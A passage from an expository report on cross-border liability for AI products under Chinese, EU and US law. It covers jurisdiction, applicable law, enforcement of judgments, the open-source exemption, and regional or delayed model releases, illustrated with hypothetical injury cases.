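China's compensation rules have no separate category for importers, so an injured person would normally sue the importer as a seller. According to Chambers, the injured person does not have to prove that the seller was at fault. If the manufacturer caused the defect, the seller can recover what it paid from the manufacturer, but it bears the risk that the manufacturer is abroad and will not pay. The Supreme People's Court also treats a company that puts its name or trademark on a product as its manufacturer.

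She can also sue the foreign manufacturer directly. According to Chambers, a Chinese court may hear the case if the damage occurred in China, even if the company made and sold the product elsewhere. Lin (2024), of Wuhan University, lists other grounds in the amended Civil Procedure Law, including a representative office or seizable property in China. Since January 2024, any "other appropriate connection" between China and the dispute can be enough.

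All of these rules are in force. The 2023 draft, which is not law, has no special rule for foreign developers. Someone injured by a foreign online model would still have to either persuade the court that the model is a product or prove fault.

### The court and the applicable law in the EU

The AI Act covers foreign providers that place AI systems on the EU market or whose systems produce output used there. Fossati points out in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU* that the revised Directive has no such rule. The Directive applies only through the law of a member state, so a court must first decide whether it can hear the case and which country's law governs it.

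For most claims against defendants outside the EU, each member state decides which cases its courts can hear. A German court can hear a claim if the injury happened in Germany. EAPIL's *The European Commission Issues Its Report* (2025), a summary by an association of specialists in cross-border law, reports that the Commission sees "unequal access to justice" in these national differences and is considering common rules. The place of harm is usually clear for a bodily injury, but if an AI agent in Virginia deletes a German's photographs from a server in Iowa, a judge could locate the damage in Germany or the United States.

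Most member states then apply the European Union's Rome II Regulation. If both sides live in the same country, its law normally applies. Otherwise, under Article 5, the court applies the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was marketed there. If it was not, the court applies the law of the country where she acquired the product or, failing that, the country where the damage occurred, in each case only if the product was marketed there. A company that could not reasonably foresee marketing in the relevant country can rely on the law of its home country. Some states, including Finland and France, apply the Hague Convention of 1973 instead, but it normally leads to the same law for a person injured in her home country.

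The law that applies to the claim also governs the developer's defences and any presumptions. If the Finnish bill passes, a Finnish patient suing an American developer therefore keeps the benefit of Finland's exclusion of the development risk defence. Rules on obtaining documents are procedural, so they normally come from the law of the court hearing the case.

Separate regional versions make Article 5 harder to apply. If a developer offers a chatbot with a strict medical filter in Germany but without that filter in the United States, and a German tourist uses the American version in Chicago, it is unclear whether "the product" was marketed in Germany. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the term covers only the item that caused the harm, or also near-identical items or any product of the same type.

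### A choice for Chinese victims

China's conflict-of-laws statute, which WIPO publishes in English, also starts with the law of the place where the victim lives. But the victim can instead choose the law of the manufacturer's principal place of business or of the place of damage. A patient in Chengdu whose care robot comes from a Munich company could ask the Chinese court to apply German law, to benefit from the EU rule that research published after release can defeat the development risk defence.

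The choice may help her little, because the Directive covers products supplied in the EU and her robot was sold in China. Her case would be stronger if it involved a chatbot provided to both markets from the same servers, since the developer would have released the same model in the EU. But under Article 8 of the Chinese statute, the court classifies the claim by Chinese law. If it follows the Hangzhou judgment and treats the chatbot as a service, the special rule for products does not apply. Under the general rule for torts, the court then applies the law of the place where the wrongful act occurred, or of the country where both sides live, and she cannot choose the law on her own.

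### A closed model from California

Marta's chatbot told her to take methotrexate every day. In this example, its developer is in San Francisco, keeps the model on its own servers and supplies German users through an Irish subsidiary.

Marta can sue the subsidiary as importer in Germany, because she was injured there. German law applies, since the developer marketed the chatbot in Germany. A clause in the terms of use selecting Californian law does not change this, because Rome II allows such agreements before an injury only when all parties are acting commercially. If Marta wins, she can enforce the judgment in Ireland without first asking an Irish court to declare it enforceable.

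If the subsidiary has too little money, she needs a judgment against the parent company and has to enforce it in the United States. She can't rely on a general treaty, because the United States signed the Hague Judgments Convention in March 2022 but had not ratified it by May 2026. However, California is one of 38 states that, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, have adopted one of two uniform laws under which courts presume that a final foreign money judgment should be recognized.

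The developer's best arguments against recognition look weak here:

- The German court must have had jurisdiction by American constitutional standards, and a developer that sought German customers can hardly deny that it did.
- American courts may reject a judgment that offends public policy, for example one based on a presumption of causation that nobody can rebut. The presumptions in the revised Directive are all rebuttable.
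- They may also refuse a judgment obtained in breach of an arbitration clause, but a developer that never raised the clause in Germany may have lost this objection.

American courts do not enforce foreign fines under these laws, so Marta can enforce a damages award against an American developer in the United States more easily than regulators can enforce a fine under the AI Act.

If the model injures thousands of people, a consumer association can bring a collective claim. EAPIL reports that such claims would usually have to be filed in more than one court, because the European rules on jurisdiction were not written for them. Suing the subsidiary in Ireland, where it is based, could avoid this.

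The result changes if the developer has blocked users in the EU and Marta uses a virtual private network (VPN) to hide her location and get around the block. The developer can then argue that it never placed the chatbot on the EU market, which is a complete defence. It can also argue that German law does not apply because it could not foresee the chatbot being marketed in Germany, and an American court might doubt the German court's jurisdiction. Withholding a model from the EU therefore removes most of a developer's exposure to EU product liability, unless another company brings the model in.

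### When free software is still commercial

The revised Directive exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a student who publishes a small model on an open repository is not liable under it if the model injures someone. Recital 14 states that the exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, and that uploading such software to a repository does not in itself count as supplying it on the market.

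Supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges for it. It is also commercial if the supplier asks for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The rules therefore cover a free chatbot whose supplier uses customers' conversations for advertising.

Frontier developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, often neither charge for the download nor collect data from it, but they may use the free model to attract customers to a paid online version. They can argue that recital 14 protects this kind of sharing. The opposing argument is that Article 4 covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity, and recital 26 gives the example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign. The Cyber Resilience Act also treats an intention to make money from related services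 as a sign of commercial activity. A court would probably look at the developer's business as a whole, so a company that gives away weights to sell its cloud service should expect to be liable.

The developer must also show that its model is open-source. Recital 14 describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which everyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. A developer that publishes weights without the training code may not meet this description, and one whose licence excludes certain users or countries has an even weaker case.

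| How the model reaches the injured person | Is the model's developer liable? | Is the company that built it into a product liable? |
|---|---|---|
| **A university's free model, downloaded by the user** | No | There is no such company |
| **A university's free model in a company's robot** | No | Yes |
| **Free weights that promote a developer's paid service, in a company's robot** | Probably | Yes |
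| **A paid online model in a company's robot** | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, the injured person has to rely on other rules, such as fault liability. In the second, recital 15 places all liability on the company that used the free model in its business.

### Open weights from Hangzhou

A developer in Hangzhou publishes a model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them and disclaims all liability. A Munich company builds the model into a care robot, and the robot tells a man in Dresden to take a weekly medicine every day.

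He can sue the Munich company in Germany for his entire loss without knowing where the model came from. He can probably also sue the developer if it published the weights to promote a paid service. Under Article 15, the disclaimer does not bind him.

The Munich company will want to recover what it paid from the Hangzhou developer. The Directive leaves such claims largely to national law, so the disclaimer may well defeat this one. Its only express rule lets small software makers agree with a customer that the customer will not seek to recover its payments from them. The Directive does not settle whether a large developer can obtain the same protection.

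Even a German judgment against the developer would be hard to enforce in China. HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement* did not list China as a party to the Hague Judgments Convention in May 2025, and China has no treaty with Germany on such judgments. Chinese courts can still enforce a foreign judgment on the basis of reciprocity. Since 2022 they have not required proof that the other country has enforced a Chinese judgment, and it can be enough that its law would allow this. Courts in Wuhan and Beijing have recognised German insolvency decisions, but a court in Saarbrücken refused to recognise a Chinese judgment in 2021 because it doubted that China would recognise German ones.

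The Munich company will therefore probably bear the loss, so it has reason to choose its model carefully. It can at least examine downloaded weights much more closely than a model it can reach only online. It should also count liability as part of the price. If it expects the model's errors to lead to 300,000 euros a year in claims, a free model is more expensive than an equally good one that costs 200,000 euros a year and comes with a reliable promise to cover those claims.

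The Hangzhou developer can ignore most claims from Germany as long as it has no assets in the EU or in another country that enforces German judgments, so it has less reason to be careful. This weakens the argument that strict liability will make developers of open models test them more.

### One safety standard for the world

Because legal systems differ, developers might build every model to the strictest country's standard, make separate versions for different regions, or delay or withhold releases in the EU.

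A single standard makes sense for developers when separate versions are expensive. Training a second frontier model would cost far more than adding a filter or switching off a feature in one region. Developers are therefore more likely to use the same model across markets than the same filters and features.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 fits this pattern, since users in Europe and the United States received it at the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that summer, and the tests in its safety chapter apply to the model that users everywhere share. Google said it hoped the Code would promote Europeans' access to secure AI tools. But the Code was written under the AI Act, not liability law. All three companies had published their own safety frameworks before the Code appeared, so they may have been following their own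 standards rather than adopting Europe's.

The United States may be a stricter market than the EU. Product liability there is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. But in May 2025, after a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. American claimants can also obtain far more internal documents than most European claimants can, and juries can award punitive damages. A California developer that prepares for such lawsuits may already have run many of the tests that EU liability would encourage.

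### Regional versions and late releases

Separate versions and delayed releases are easier to find. The table lists each company's stated reason and the area of law it points to.

| Release | What happened | Stated reason | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's Bard chatbot, 2023** | Reached 180 countries in May but the EU only in July | Google wanted to consult experts, regulators and policymakers first | Privacy |
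| **Apple Intelligence, 2024** | Reached iPhones in the EU about five months after the United States | Duties to open its systems to competitors could weaken privacy and security | Competition |
| **Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images, 2024** | The licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Mainly privacy |
| **Meta AI assistant, 2025** | Reached the EU with text functions only | Europe's complex regulatory system | Mainly privacy |
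| **Tencent's Hunyuan models, from 2024** | The licence excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea | None in the licence | Unclear |
| **ChatGPT Health, 2026** | Started outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom | None in the announcement | Unclear |

Bard was delayed over privacy because Ireland's data protection authority said that Google had not given it enough information. Meta did not name a law when it announced that it would withhold its models, but the news site Axios reported that the problem was complying with EU privacy rules when training on Europeans' data. Meta had paused the launch of its assistant in June 2024 after the Irish authority objected to its training plans.

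A model can still reach users in a region that its licence excludes. Llama 3.2's exclusion did not apply to people who only used a product containing the model, so an American company could build Llama into an app and offer it to Germans, even though a German company could not build the same app. If the app injured someone, the American company would be liable as its manufacturer. Meta could also be liable for its component, though it would cite the licence in its defence.

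No company in these cases gave product liability as its reason. This is only weak evidence that liability played no part, because Apple and Meta were both disputing EU rules at the time and had an interest in blaming the ones they disliked most, and a company gains little from announcing that it fears its product will injure people. The revised Directive did not govern any of these releases, because they all came before its cut-off date. Companies could have anticipated it once they knew its final text in late 2024, but Google delayed Bard before then.

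ChatGPT Health is the most plausible candidate, because a wrong answer about someone's health can cause an injury that strict liability covers. But the service also handles medical records, which EU privacy law protects strictly, and it could raise questions under medical device rules. The exclusion of the United Kingdom, as in Tencent's licence, suggests that the revised Directive was not the only reason, because the Directive does not apply there. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that Britain's product liability rules have not changed so far, although the Law Commission is working on proposals for reform.

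If liability leads companies to withhold products, they will probably withhold individual features before whole models. Under the incentive model, a company leaves a market when expected claims exceed its profit there. A general chatbot may earn hundreds of millions of euros in the EU, but if its medical function would earn 5 million and lead to 8 million in claims, the developer would do better to switch off that function in the EU and keep the chatbot. If several health and household features were missing in the EU from 2027, that would be some evidence for this, especially if they were available in countries with similar privacy laws but weaker liability.

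### Why Chinese liability has little effect on foreign developers

Foreign frontier AI services are largely unavailable in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than half owned by businesses from unsupported regions such as China, citing legal, regulatory and security risks. A foreign company would also have to pass China's security assessment to offer a public chatbot there.

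Some people in China still reach these services through a VPN. If one of them were injured, a court in Chengdu could hear the claim because the damage would have occurred in China. But if the user tried to enforce the judgment in California, a developer that had tried to keep Chinese users out could object that the Chinese court had no jurisdiction over it by American standards. A judgment against the developer for a chatbot's defamation of the user would be even harder to enforce, because American courts enforce foreign defamation judgments only if the defendant would also have been liable under American free-speech standards.

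Chinese liability matters more to foreign companies that sell physical products containing AI, especially cars. Tesla has had to develop its driver assistance for China partly separately. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2025 that China did not let Tesla take its training videos out of the country, and that the American government did not let it train the system in China. Those restrictions concern data and technology exports. For defects in cars on Chinese roads, Tesla faces the same strict liability as a Chinese carmaker, and its Shanghai factory is an asset against which an injured driver could enforce a judgment.
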